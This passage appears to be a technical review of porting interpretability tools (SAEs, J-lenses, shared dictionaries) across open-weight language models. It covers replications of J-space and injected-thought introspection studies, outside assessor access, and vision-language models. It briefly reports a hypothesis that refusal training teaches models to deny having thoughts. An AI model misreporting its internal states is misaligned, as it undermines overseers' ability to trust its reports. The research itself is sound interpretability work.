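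The group tested the method on GPT-2, three Qwen 2.5 models, Ministral 8B and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. To check whether translation preserved the concepts, they ranked passages by each translated direction and compared the ranking with the passages that activated the original Gemma entry. They scored the match by average precision, which is higher when the right passages rank near the top. The scores were 0.36 to 0.49, against 0.046 for random ranking, so the rankings were far better than chance but still put many wrong passages near the top.

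A second test was more favourable. The group took 454 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that had reliable descriptions, and used text about each concept to search for the matching neuron. The right one nearly always came first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.03, so the restriction on *T* matters a great deal. The test gives little evidence about neurons whose function is hard to describe, because the group excluded them.

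Steering was scored by how far it raised the share of texts expressing a concept from its usual level towards 100%. It closed about 24% of that gap in GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 3B, 27–55% in single layers of Llama, and 85% when applied to several Llama layers at once. Steering in random directions closed 1–7%. Each figure is for the steering strength that worked best, and clumsy text does not lower the score.

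### One dictionary for several models

Alignment starts from a dictionary made for one model. Ognev and colleagues instead trained a single dictionary of 32,768 entries jointly on four base models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each entry is supposed to mean the same thing in all four models.

To compare models with different tokenizers, a program moves through the four token sequences until all of them have covered exactly the same text, then records each model's activation at that point. Each model's encoder scores every entry, and the 128 entries with the highest combined scores are selected. The scores must be put on the same scale before they are added. As an invented example, suppose one model scores three entries (2, 1, 0) and another scores them (0, 300, 400). The raw scores add up to (2, 301, 400), so the third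 entry ranks first because the second model's scores are so much larger. Dividing each list by its Euclidean length first gives (0.89, 0.45, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), which add up to (0.89, 1.05, 0.8), so the second entry, which both models use, ranks first. In the real experiment, Gemma supplied 93% of the total score without this step.

Each decoder then has to rebuild its own model's activation, both from that model's strengths and from the other models' strengths. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model determines which entries all the models use. This prepares the dictionary for normal use, when a researcher runs only one model.

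When each model chose alone, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. The group also compared the 50 positions that activated each entry most in each model. For a typical entry that all the models used regularly, two models had 37 of these positions in common, and all four had 26. When the group trained separate SAEs and paired their entries afterwards, two models had only 15 in common.

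The evidence on labels is weaker. A single shared label was clear enough to pass the group's threshold in 10.6% of cases, slightly better than for the separate SAEs (4–10%), but automatic labelling still failed for most entries. Labels that passed in at least one model usually fitted in the others. The entries' effects on output were only moderately alike, with a correlation of 0.48 between models, so two models can represent the same concept with the same entry but use it differently.

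To add a fifth model, the researchers keep the existing dictionary fixed and train only a new encoder and decoder, using the original models' choices of entries as a guide. They tested this on several models:

| Added model | What makes it different | Explained variance, relative to its own SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four originals, left out in turn | Nothing unusual | 98% on average |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Mostly linear attention, a different way of moving information between positions | 97% |
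| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Chat-trained | 101% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | Made by a different company | 101% |

The group also tried an Atlas-style linear alignment on its own dictionary, but the alignment reached only 69% for Gemma and 67% for Qwen3.5. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Puri's group, whose method aims to find and steer concepts, not to rebuild activations. The gap was much smaller for agreement between activation strengths (0.72 against 0.79 for Gemma).

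Sharing mainly saves the work of labeling entries. The new encoder and decoder still have as many parameters as a fresh SAE with the same number of entries, and training them requires running the original models on the same text. The method has not been tested on large models, and the published dictionary covers only one depth, about 85% of the way through each model.

### The cost of starting from scratch

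Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers. An SAE with 65,536 entries for one layer has an encoder and a decoder of 65,536 × 4,096 ≈ 268 million parameters each, or 537 million in total. SAEs for all 32 layers have about 17 billion parameters, roughly twice as many as the model itself. A J-lens needs one matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 17 million numbers per layer, so the matrices for all 32 layers together have 537 million, as many as a single SAE.

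| Option | Numbers to fit for one layer of width 4,096 | Text used in published examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse a base model's SAE | None | Only enough to test it |
| Train that SAE further | 537 million, from a good starting point | 5 million tokens |
| Align with a labelled dictionary of 16,384 entries | 67 million | 500,000 passages, about 15 million tokens |
| Attach to a shared dictionary of 32,768 entries | 268 million | About 4 million positions |
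| Train a new SAE with 65,536 entries | 537 million | Usually a billion tokens or more |
| Fit a J-lens | 17 million | 25 to 1,000 texts, often of 128 tokens |

Training SAEs takes a lot of storage. At two bytes per number, a billion activations from one layer take up about 8 terabytes, and a billion from each of the 32 layers take up about 262 terabytes. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the original Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2, used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, and that its activations took up 20 pebibytes. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) reported about 110 petabytes of stored data.

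Tools that span several layers are far larger. In a cross-layer transcoder, features at each layer write to that layer and every later one, so a 32-layer model needs 528 sets of output directions instead of 32. With 65,536 features per layer, the transcoder would have roughly 150 billion parameters. McDougall's group trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, the group provides crosscoders that cover four layers.

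Fitting a J-lens requires very little text, but more computation than the amount of text suggests. For each text, an exact calculation works backwards through the model once for every number in the final stream, which is 4,096 times for Llama 3.1 8B. A thousand texts of 128 tokens therefore take as much backward computation as a single pass over 524 million tokens. *jspace-lenses* uses 32 random combinations of these numbers instead, which reduces the computation but adds some noise. Using fewer texts also reduces the computation. A different collection, also called *jspace-lenses*, includes a lens for a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that its maker fitted overnight on a laptop, using 40 texts.

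Using fewer texts can make the early layers unreliable. *olmo-3-7b-jlens* warns that early layers may not have converged even after 1,000 texts, while later layers converge well, and recommends stating which layers have been validated.

A new SAE also needs labels for tens of thousands of entries per layer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the Neuronpedia blog, Lin and Chanin (2026) fed SAE directions from Gemma 3 27B into an NLA's verbalizer to generate labels, which costs less than asking a leading model to read example passages. Some of the labels were reasonable, but Lin and Chanin could not explain why the method worked and recommended treating the results with great caution.

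### What researchers can already download

Before fitting a dictionary, it makes sense to check whether one already exists. Llama Scope (2024) covers Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* added a dictionary for one layer of the 70B model in January 2025. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides dictionaries for every layer of seven models, including Qwen3-8B, whose dictionaries are exactly the size used in the calculation above. All but one of the seven are base models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore offers dictionaries for chat versions of Qwen3. These were trained on public text so that others can repeat the work.

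Anthropic released NLAs for four open-weight models, according to a comment in instagraham's forum thread *Natural Language Autoencoders*, and Neuronpedia runs two of them online. J-lenses are spreading fastest. Neuronpedia had them for 36 models in July 2026, the month Anthropic published the method, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* adds matched J-lenses and R-lenses for eight models.

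| Release | Date | Models | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs on the residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; transcoders |
| Goodfire | January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | SAEs for one layer each (19 and 50) |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | SAEs and transcoders for every layer; up to about 1 million entries in four layers |
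| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | SAEs on the residual stream of every layer; 32,000 to 128,000 entries |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | June 2026 | Qwen3 chat models, 1.7B to 8B | SAEs on the residual stream, attention and MLP outputs |
| NLAs from Anthropic | May 2026 | Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Llama 3.3 70B | Online for layer 41 of Gemma 27B and layer 53 of Llama 70B |
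| Neuronpedia's J-lenses | July 2026 | 36 models, up to 70B | One matrix per layer |
| J-lens and R-lens pairs | 2026 | Eight models, 4B to about 280B | One matrix per layer for each lens |

Other SAEs cover single middle layers of models such as Qwen 3 32B and Olmo 3 32B.

Models of up to about 35 billion parameters have the best coverage. The table lists only one dictionary for a larger model, and it covers a single layer of Llama 3.3 70B. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash has lenses but no dictionary. Open-weight models reached about a trillion parameters in 2025 with Moonshot's Kimi K2, but none of these releases covers a model of that size.

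The newest model families also have few tools. solarkyle's collection has J-lenses for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, but the dictionaries in the table cover nothing newer than Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that Google's team has given basic SAE research a lower priority, so Google may not release more dictionaries soon.

### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning models

Many large open-weight models are mixtures of experts, like the Qwen model in Goodfire's neuron study. Their residual stream is still a single vector, so an ordinary SAE can be trained on it. The stream can be narrow for the model's size. Qwen3-30B-A3B's has 2,048 dimensions, the same as the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's. The Qwen team expected finer-grained features in its mixture-of-experts models and released dictionaries for them with up to 64 entries per dimension, compared with 16 for ordinary models.

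Residual-stream dictionaries don't show which expert produced a feature. A transcoder would be more informative, but it would have to approximate the router as well as all the experts. None of the mixture-of-experts releases in the table includes a transcoder.

Width is also the reason lenses exist for larger models than dictionaries do. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 layers of width 4,096, so its J-lens matrices contain only about a third more numbers than those for Llama 3.1 8B. Fitting them still requires enough hardware to run the model and compute gradients.

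The router also complicates lenses. A Jacobian measures the effect of tiny changes, which are almost never enough to send a token to a different expert, so a lens leaves out the effect of such a switch. The R-lens needs further rules for the backward calculation. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* holds the router constant and multiplies the gradient through the shared expert by four, because these settings gave the best readouts on each model. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B it uses the rules for ordinary models, so differences between the lenses may come from the settings rather than the models.

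In reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, researchers can look for reasoning features by comparing the entries that fire on chains of thought with those that fire on ordinary text. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) warns that the entries found this way may reflect incidental patterns in the text. For example, an entry that fires when a model writes "wait" could represent a change of mind or just the word. Checking whether the entry also fires on stories in which people wait for buses would help distinguish the two.

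Text length is also a concern, because many tools were fitted on passages of about 128 tokens and a chain of thought can be a hundred times longer. Puri and colleagues did about as well with a reasoning-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B as with the other two, but they tested it on general text, so the result does not show that the alignment holds late in a long chain of thought.

### Recognising a failed port

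Some apparent failures are mistakes in preparing the data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) documents that released SAEs differ in how their inputs must be prepared. The Gemma and Llama SAEs exclude tokens that mark the start and end of a text. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 require the user to subtract an average and rescale each activation first. The Qwen-Scope SAEs were trained without activations that had very large norms, but the threshold was not specified, so users cannot tell exactly which activations the SAEs were meant to handle.

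Reproducing a published tool is a good test of new code. Before fitting lenses to Olmo 3 7B at different stages of training, *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* used the same code to refit a published lens for Qwen3.5-4B. The refit and published directions for 12 test words matched with a cosine similarity of 0.998, so a bug is an unlikely cause of any odd readouts from the Olmo lenses.

Once the setup is right, reconstruction is the quickest check. Researchers should compare the explained variance with the tool's score on its original model, and report each model and token type separately, because averages can hide a complete failure. Ognev and colleagues tested SPARC, an earlier type of shared dictionary, with entries selected separately for each model. It explained 61% of the variance on average, but the figure was about 73–75% for three models and only 25% for Gemma. Results also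 depend on which models are used to select the entries. An early attempt to attach Qwen3.5-2B worked well when the entries were selected using the original models, but reached only 43% of a dedicated SAE's performance when they were selected using Qwen alone.

Labels can be wrong even when reconstruction is good. In the rotated example, the dictionary reconstructed a French sentence perfectly but labeled it "dog". Researchers can catch such errors by collecting the passages that most activate an entry in the new model and checking them, along with passages that nearly fit, against the old label.

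Steering can fail by having no effect, by producing the wrong concept or by damaging the text. When Puri's group steered Llama towards "Reddit comments" while it told a joke, the model began repeating that it was not sure it understood the joke. Steering with a random direction of the same strength shows how much of the damage comes from the strength alone. It also helps to test whether the entry could steer its original model, because some never could. In Ognev's shared dictionary, entries that detected particular tokens did not steer any of the models, however well their labels transferred.

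## Repeating closed-model findings on open-weight models

A researcher with a well-fitted tool can try to repeat what a company reported about its own closed model. But the experiment has to run on a different model, so the result may differ even if every step worked. Differences in size, training or tools could be the cause, as could an important setting missing from the published account. The original result may also have been wrong, or right for a different reason than the one reported.

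| Possible cause | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The model is too small | The same code on several sizes from one family |
| The model had different training | The same code on copies saved before and after each training stage |
| The tool is weaker | Questions with known answers, two fits on separate texts, and a second method |
| The account omits a detail | The original code on the new model, or the outsider's code on the original model |
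| The first result was wrong | The missing control, added on both models |

Outsiders can make the first three comparisons, but the last two usually require access to the closed model at some point. A successful replication can also mislead, because an exact copy of an experiment lacks any control that the original lacked.

### The J-space on Qwen 3.6

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and Sofroniew's group reported that Claude reasons with the concepts in its J-space, the small part of its activations that a few J-lens vectors can account for. The group also reported that Claude can bring concepts into the J-space on instruction and use the same concept for many tasks, while routine processing mostly bypasses the J-space. The group calls this last property selectivity, and Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe a test of it in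 *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. After the group replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French but kept writing in Spanish.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to repeat the work on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, using an advance draft from Anthropic. They fitted a lens on 25 texts of 128 tokens, skipping the first four tokens of each, which had unusually large activations. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives the results.

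| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept to change what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to think about something | Moderate success |
| Finding distinct groups of layers | Similar groups, but less clean |
| Multilingual and typo tests | Repeated |
| Word associations | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success because the test accepted only one answer |
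| Changing the intermediate step of a factual question | Weak effect, and swapping the final answer worked better |
| Arithmetic and poetry | Failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims hold on Qwen. The first few rows support this better than the last two. On Qwen, the lens could read relevant concepts, and changing them had some effect. The evidence that a model computes with these concepts step by step mostly did not replicate. One of the experiments that failed was arithmetic, which Nanda had found especially convincing on Claude because successive intermediate results appeared in successive bands of layers.

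He suggests that his factual questions were too easy because they used pairs, such as France and Paris, that are closely related inside the model. For arithmetic and poetry, he suspects experimenter error or a less capable model. Harder questions would test the first explanation, and running the same code on a stronger open model would help separate the other two.

The group also found that Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, ranked high in the lens on ambiguous text, including crossword clues and gibberish. The Claude paper had not reported this. When the researchers pushed activations away from these tokens, Qwen became less likely to recognise puns. However, removing these tokens' directions had little effect, and Nanda calls the work preliminary. A model whose vocabulary is mostly English may have no single token for such a concept,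 so the J-lens could reveal the concept in one model and miss it in another that shares it.

### Smaller models, larger models and transplants

*JLence* reports reproducing five of six headline findings on a single Mac, using two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The list of findings comes from a post by Nikolenko that had already covered small models, so the close numerical matches are between two informal reimplementations and do not show that small models match Claude.

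The J-lens worked well on Gemma 2 9B. On a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, it ranked "Paris" first at layer 25 of 42, six layers before the logit lens did. Swapping France for China in the chat version changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. But the same swap changed its answer for the capital of Germany from Berlin to Beijing, so it seems to have affected European countries in general. On Qwen2.5-7B, the answer about Germany had stayed the same.

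Selectivity was the finding that did not repeat. When *JLence* swapped Spanish for French in Gemma 2 9B, the model changed its answer about the language and also began writing in French. *JLence* also removed 40 J-space directions and compared the damage with that from removing a random subspace of the same size.

| Ability | Drop without J-space directions | Drop without random directions |
|---|---|---|
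| Multi-step reasoning | 35.6% | 31.8% |
| Automatic abilities | 17.4% | 42.9% |

The author counts this as a failure because reasoning suffered about equally whether J-space or random directions were removed. But the result is more ambiguous, because removing J-space directions hurt reasoning twice as much as automatic abilities, while removing random directions did the reverse. The author blames the models' small size, but also used a simpler method of finding the J-space than Anthropic did. Running Anthropic's method on the same models would show which difference matters.

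Other evidence on size is mixed. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens predicted the model's next token at least as well as the J-lens. On the 7B model, the J-lens did better, with 10.7% agreement at layer 19 against 2.7% for the logit lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* extends its test from a 124-million-parameter model to a 355-million-parameter one, where the J-lens still lost at 22 of 23 layers. On tokens further ahead, its deficit was 8–9 nats on the smaller model and 5–7 on the larger. This is weak evidence for an effect of size, although the post's author draws the opposite conclusion because the larger model's deficit grew as the predicted token got further away. The settings may also need to change with size. Neuronpedia found that swaps easily overwhelmed smaller models and worked better when they covered fewer layers.

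In *J-space, open models*, Elie asked whether J-space structure transfers between models, when it forms in training and how it scales. To compare two models, Elie took the J-lens vectors for 4,096 common tokens and checked whether pairs of tokens with similar vector directions in one model also had them in the other. Rotating either model's residual stream does not affect this measure. Two fits of one model scored about 0.997, while different models at matching depths scored 0.5 to 0.7. This partial similarity makes it plausible that some directions would work after translation into another model, but it gives no reason to expect a whole set of directions to transfer intact.

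Such scores also need a suitable baseline. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports a raw cosine similarity of 0.509 between the lenses of a randomly initialised model and those of the fully trained one, because much of each lens passes the activation through. After subtracting this part, the score is 0.008, and similarity to the final model rises steadily through training. Elie's measure is different, but comparing the models' unembeddings alone would show how much of the 0.5 to 0.7 comes from their output vocabularies.

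Even a real difference between two lenses may have no effect on ordinary text. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) proves that two models with identical distributions of activations can have different J-lenses. Suppose the second entry of every real activation is zero. One model could multiply that entry by 0 and another by 100, and their outputs would be the same. Their Jacobians would still differ, because a Jacobian also measures what would happen if the entry changed. The paper proposes restricting the Jacobian to directions in which real activations vary.

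Researchers have also fitted lenses to very large mixture-of-experts models. Nanda's group fitted one to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B using only four texts, in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. It did reasonably well in their tests, though they did not check it closely. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* covers a model of about 950 billion parameters and took roughly 300 GPU-hours. Lenses fitted on separate halves of its texts agreed almost perfectly, with a median score of 0.997. This shows that the fit is stable, but testing whether the model reasons with the concepts the lens identifies would require interventions like those on Claude.

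Informal work is most reliable for claims that have exact checks. The *JLence* and GPT-2 experimenters both confirmed that their J-lens code reproduces the logit lens exactly when the Jacobian is the identity matrix, and compared their Jacobians with the effects of small direct changes to the activations. These checks catch bugs in the code but not bad measurements. In one GPT-2 test, a simplified J-lens seemed to perform better at 7 of 11 layers, until the author noticed its top predictions were all generic filler such as commas and spaces.

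Elie describes the J-space project as "vibe coded", with an AI agent running most experiments. The project first found that the effect of a change in the middle layers hardly faded between 12 and 96 tokens after the change. But in one Qwen model, 56% of the effect remained in texts of 128 tokens and only 26% in texts of 4,096. Elie repeated the measurement and published the correction, so the error did little harm. The evidence that intermediate concepts appear early is stronger, because separate implementations found this in several models.

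### Detecting injected concepts

Introspection studies test whether a model can report on its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey steered Claude models towards a concept while asking whether they noticed anything. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought". The concept vectors came from "Tell me about" prompts, as in the J-space experiments. The model succeeded if it reported a thought before writing the concept word and then named the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already written the word could infer the injection from its own text.

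At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the production models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injection did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree was an unlikely explanation.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) used 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B.

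| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not separated here | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | Up to 53.9% | Up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 31.7% | Up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat version | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The models cannot be ranked from the table, because the research groups used different injection strengths and scoring rules. Lederman and Mahowald, for example, left out incoherent replies. Zero false positives in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. Still, the basic result repeats on models from three other companies.

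The finding does not repeat on every version of a model. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported noticing a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar's group also tested the saved training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B and found that the ability to notice a thought first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on the preferred answers alone did not produce it. An attempt to replicate the finding on an earlier stage would have failed because of the model's training.

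The refusal direction makes a model more likely to decline requests. Macar's group suspects that learning to refuse also teaches models to deny having thoughts, which would explain why removing the direction raises detection so much. Open weights also let the group trace part of the mechanism. Features soon after the injected layer respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "No".

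Detecting an injection seems to be largely separate from identifying the injected concept. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald also asked questions whose answer should always be "no". At one layer and strength, the steered model answered "yes" in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it answered "yes" to either question, so a tendency to say "yes" explains only part of the result at that layer and strength. At many other layers, the model was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

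*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a control that the original experiment lacked. The researchers told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both reproduced Claude's pattern, with few false positives on ordinary prompts, but both often reported an injected thought after the obsession prompt. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the obsession prompt from a real injection.

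The models may therefore detect that something is unusual without detecting that their activations were changed. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule that reports tampering whenever an activation vector is unusually long could also pass the original test. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude could copy a sentence while naming a thought injected over the same words, which suggests that it keeps the thought and the text somewhat separate. But the prompt explicitly asked about thoughts and text, so Claude did not have to work out where an anomaly came from.

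Asking a model where an injection occurred, rather than whether one did, avoids the bias towards "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that this bias fully explained the yes-or-no results on Llama 3.1 8B. The model still did far better than chance at identifying which of ten sentences the researchers had altered, provided that they injected the concept in an early layer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters could locate injections. The models gave the correct position in 48–84% of trials for one set of concepts but in only 2–21% for another, so whether a replication seems to succeed can depend on the concepts chosen.

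Accuracy also depends on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B distinguished injected from ordinary trials with 75.2% accuracy under one prompt, but accuracy fell to 37.9% under another that included a document favourable to introspection, because the false-positive rate reached 97%. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) therefore includes sham trials in its measure. Lindsey's observation replicates in open models, but the added controls weaken the case that the models are monitoring their own activations. Nobody outside Anthropic can run those controls on the Claude models Lindsey tested.

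### What outside assessors can check

Outsiders can use Anthropic's public lens code and NLAs for open-weight models to test the methods, but not to check whether a particular feature or J-space concept exists in Claude.

The strongest open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones by some months. An outside researcher whose replication fails on a weak model can try again when a more capable one is released. If the finding then appears, the first model's lack of capability was a likely cause of the failure. However, the open and closed models will still differ in training, and closed models will have advanced in the meantime.

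Agreements from autumn 2026 give a few outsiders closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

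These terms alone do not guarantee access to weights or activations. Employee-like access may well include them, but Goodfire's specialism in interpretability does not establish what its agreement permits. To check either finding properly, an assessor would need to record and change activations, choose its own controls and publish the numbers.

A developer could also run outside researchers' tests on its own closed model. Singh's group has published its code, so Anthropic could try the obsession prompt on Opus 4.1 without releasing any weights. If Claude mistook the prompt for an injection, as the open models did, the original result would be compatible with general anomaly detection. The failure on open models would more likely reflect a difference between the models if Claude could distinguish the prompt from an injection.

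## Applying the methods to models that handle images, sound or action

In the last two sections the model changed, but the input was always text. When a model also takes images, its language model may already have labelled dictionaries and lenses with the right width and coordinates, but these tools can still fail at the positions that come from the image.

### From pixels to visual tokens

A typical vision-language model has three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. Suppose someone gives it a photograph of a cat on a sofa, 336 pixels on each side. The model cuts the photograph into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. The encoder, usually a transformer too, turns each patch into a vector. Its attention heads move information between patches, so the vector for a patch of ear may also contain something about the rest of the cat. The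 projector then converts each vector to the width of the language model's residual stream. In the simplest design, it is a single matrix *P*:

visual token = *P* × (encoder's vector for the patch)

The 576 resulting vectors enter the language model where the embeddings of 576 text tokens (words or word fragments) would otherwise go. If the user's question has ten tokens, the image takes up 98% of the positions.

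Unlike a text token, a visual token has no row in the embedding table. In a photo of a cat on a cushion, one visual token may cover half an ear and part of the cushion. The whole cat may span a hundred tokens, none of which corresponds to the word "cat".

Multimodal models differ in design in ways that matter for interpretability. Gemma 3 4B, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* studies, combines 4,096 image patches into 256 visual tokens, 16 to a token. Unlike its text tokens, its visual tokens attend to each other in both directions.

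### Visual tokens in a text dictionary

The easiest option is to run an existing text SAE on the visual tokens. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They joined a frozen vision encoder to a frozen language model by training a linear projector between them on captioned images and visual questions. They then ran text SAEs on the visual tokens at each layer.

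In the early layers of two Gemma 2 models, visual tokens produced high reconstruction errors and activated many more dictionary entries than text does. They came to resemble text only in the last layers, as in an earlier study. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, however, visual tokens did not resemble text at any depth. Using a late layer therefore does not guarantee that a text dictionary will work on images, and tests on Gemma alone would not have shown this.

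The Llama result is limited because only the projector was trained, and the language model never trained on images. Models whose parts are all trained together may align images with text better.

Kravets and colleagues' remedy, VISTA, leaves the dictionary alone and retrains the projector with an extra term in the loss:

loss = (error in predicting the answer) + (average of ‖SAE(*h*) − *h*‖² over the chosen layers)

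Here *h* is the activation at a visual token. The projector has to produce vectors that the language model can use and that the text SAE can reconstruct. The dictionary's existing labels then apply to images, so it doesn't need to be relabelled. The group estimates that relabelling a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B alone would take about half a million requests to a language model.

To check the labels, they took the three entries that fired most strongly on each image at each layer and asked a language model whether at least one of their labels described something visible in the image. The share of matches roughly tripled for Gemma 2 2B with the encoder DINOv2, and Llama reached a similar level. The test is lenient because two of the three labels can be wrong.

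They also checked whether the visual token that most activated an entry lay on the right object. This depended mainly on the vision encoder. With Gemma 2 2B, the token fell inside the object's bounding box 93% of the time for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA and 20% for CLIP. CLIP learns by matching whole images to captions, so its patch vectors tend to describe the whole scene, and a background patch can activate the "cat" entry. DINOv2 learns from images alone and keeps more local detail.

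The strongest evidence for VISTA comes from steering. On 100 photographs, the researchers subtracted an entry's direction from the patches covering an object, or added the direction for a different object. A language model gave each new description a 2 for a clean change, a 1 for a change with invented details, or a 0 for a failure.

| Method | Removing an object | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA with DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
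| Best SAE trained on a vision encoder | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| VISTA with CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Same steering with DINOv2, ordinary projector | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The last row is the control, which shows that text directions had almost no useful effect on visual tokens without the realignment. Even with it, the model invented details in 49 of the 100 removals. For example, after the researchers removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person sitting there. Subtraction removes information at those token positions, and the language model replaces it with something plausible.

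VISTA is less useful for finding out why an existing model misread an image, because retraining the projector produces a different model. It suits developers who can build a more interpretable model from the start. The loss in performance seems modest. Gemma 2 2B generally did slightly worse on standard benchmarks, while Llama improved on most of them. A text dictionary also covers only the concepts it has entries for, so rare visual concepts may activate broad, imprecise entries.

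### Words for a patch

Lenses face a related problem. The J-lens lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to output, but a model outputs nothing at an image position. In November, Huang and Wang (2026) adapted the method in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, using one lens for the vision encoder and another for the language model. Both measure how a small change at an earlier position affects the final layer at text positions only, where the model can produce output. When fitting the language-model lens, Huang and Wang also gave image, text and formatting tokens the same total weight each, because a plain average over positions would have mostly reflected image tokens.

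This was not enough to make image positions readable. For almost every picture, the top of the list contained the same uninformative tokens, such as "photo", "image" and a pair of asterisks. Huang and Wang's explanation is that activations from different images share a large common component, so they subtract the average activation μ over a set of ordinary photographs before applying the lens:

readout = softmax(*U* · norm(*J*(*h* − μ)))

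Suppose the lens takes the first number of an activation as the score for "photo" and the second as the score for "bicycle". A picture of a bicycle gives (10, 3), so "photo" scores higher. If the average activation across photographs is (10, 1), subtracting it leaves (0, 2), and "bicycle" scores higher. Subtracting the average activation also greatly reduced the number of dead SAE features in AlphaFold3.

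Huang and Wang applied the centred lenses to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, as it processed 128 pictures of 32 kinds of object. The object's name became easier to read towards the end of the encoder, harder at the start of the language model, and easier again in the later layers. Someone who applied the lenses only to the first layers of the language model might conclude that the model had failed to recognise the object.

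The lens can also label single patches. In a kitchen scene, "banana", "apple" and "cup" appeared roughly where those objects were. In another picture, the lens labelled a plant pot "cup" at layer 18 of the encoder and "plant" at layer 25. These maps are less precise than they look, because the researchers chose a short list of words for each scene and coloured each patch by the best-scoring one, provided that it was among the top 10,000 in the vocabulary. A patch coloured "banana" scored higher for that word than for the others on the list, but thousands of words outside the list might have scored higher still.

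A good readout may still cover only part of a concept, because the model spreads the concept over many words. When Qwen3-VL-8B had to name the country of a Canadian flag, "Canada" ranked first just before the answer, "Canadian" seventh and "maple" 116th. Yet when Huang and Wang rebuilt the part of the activation that distinguished this flag from others, "maple" had one of the five largest weights. They expect such spreading to be more common with images, because a flag, unlike a text prompt, cannot contain the word "Canada".

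### Labelling features that fire on images

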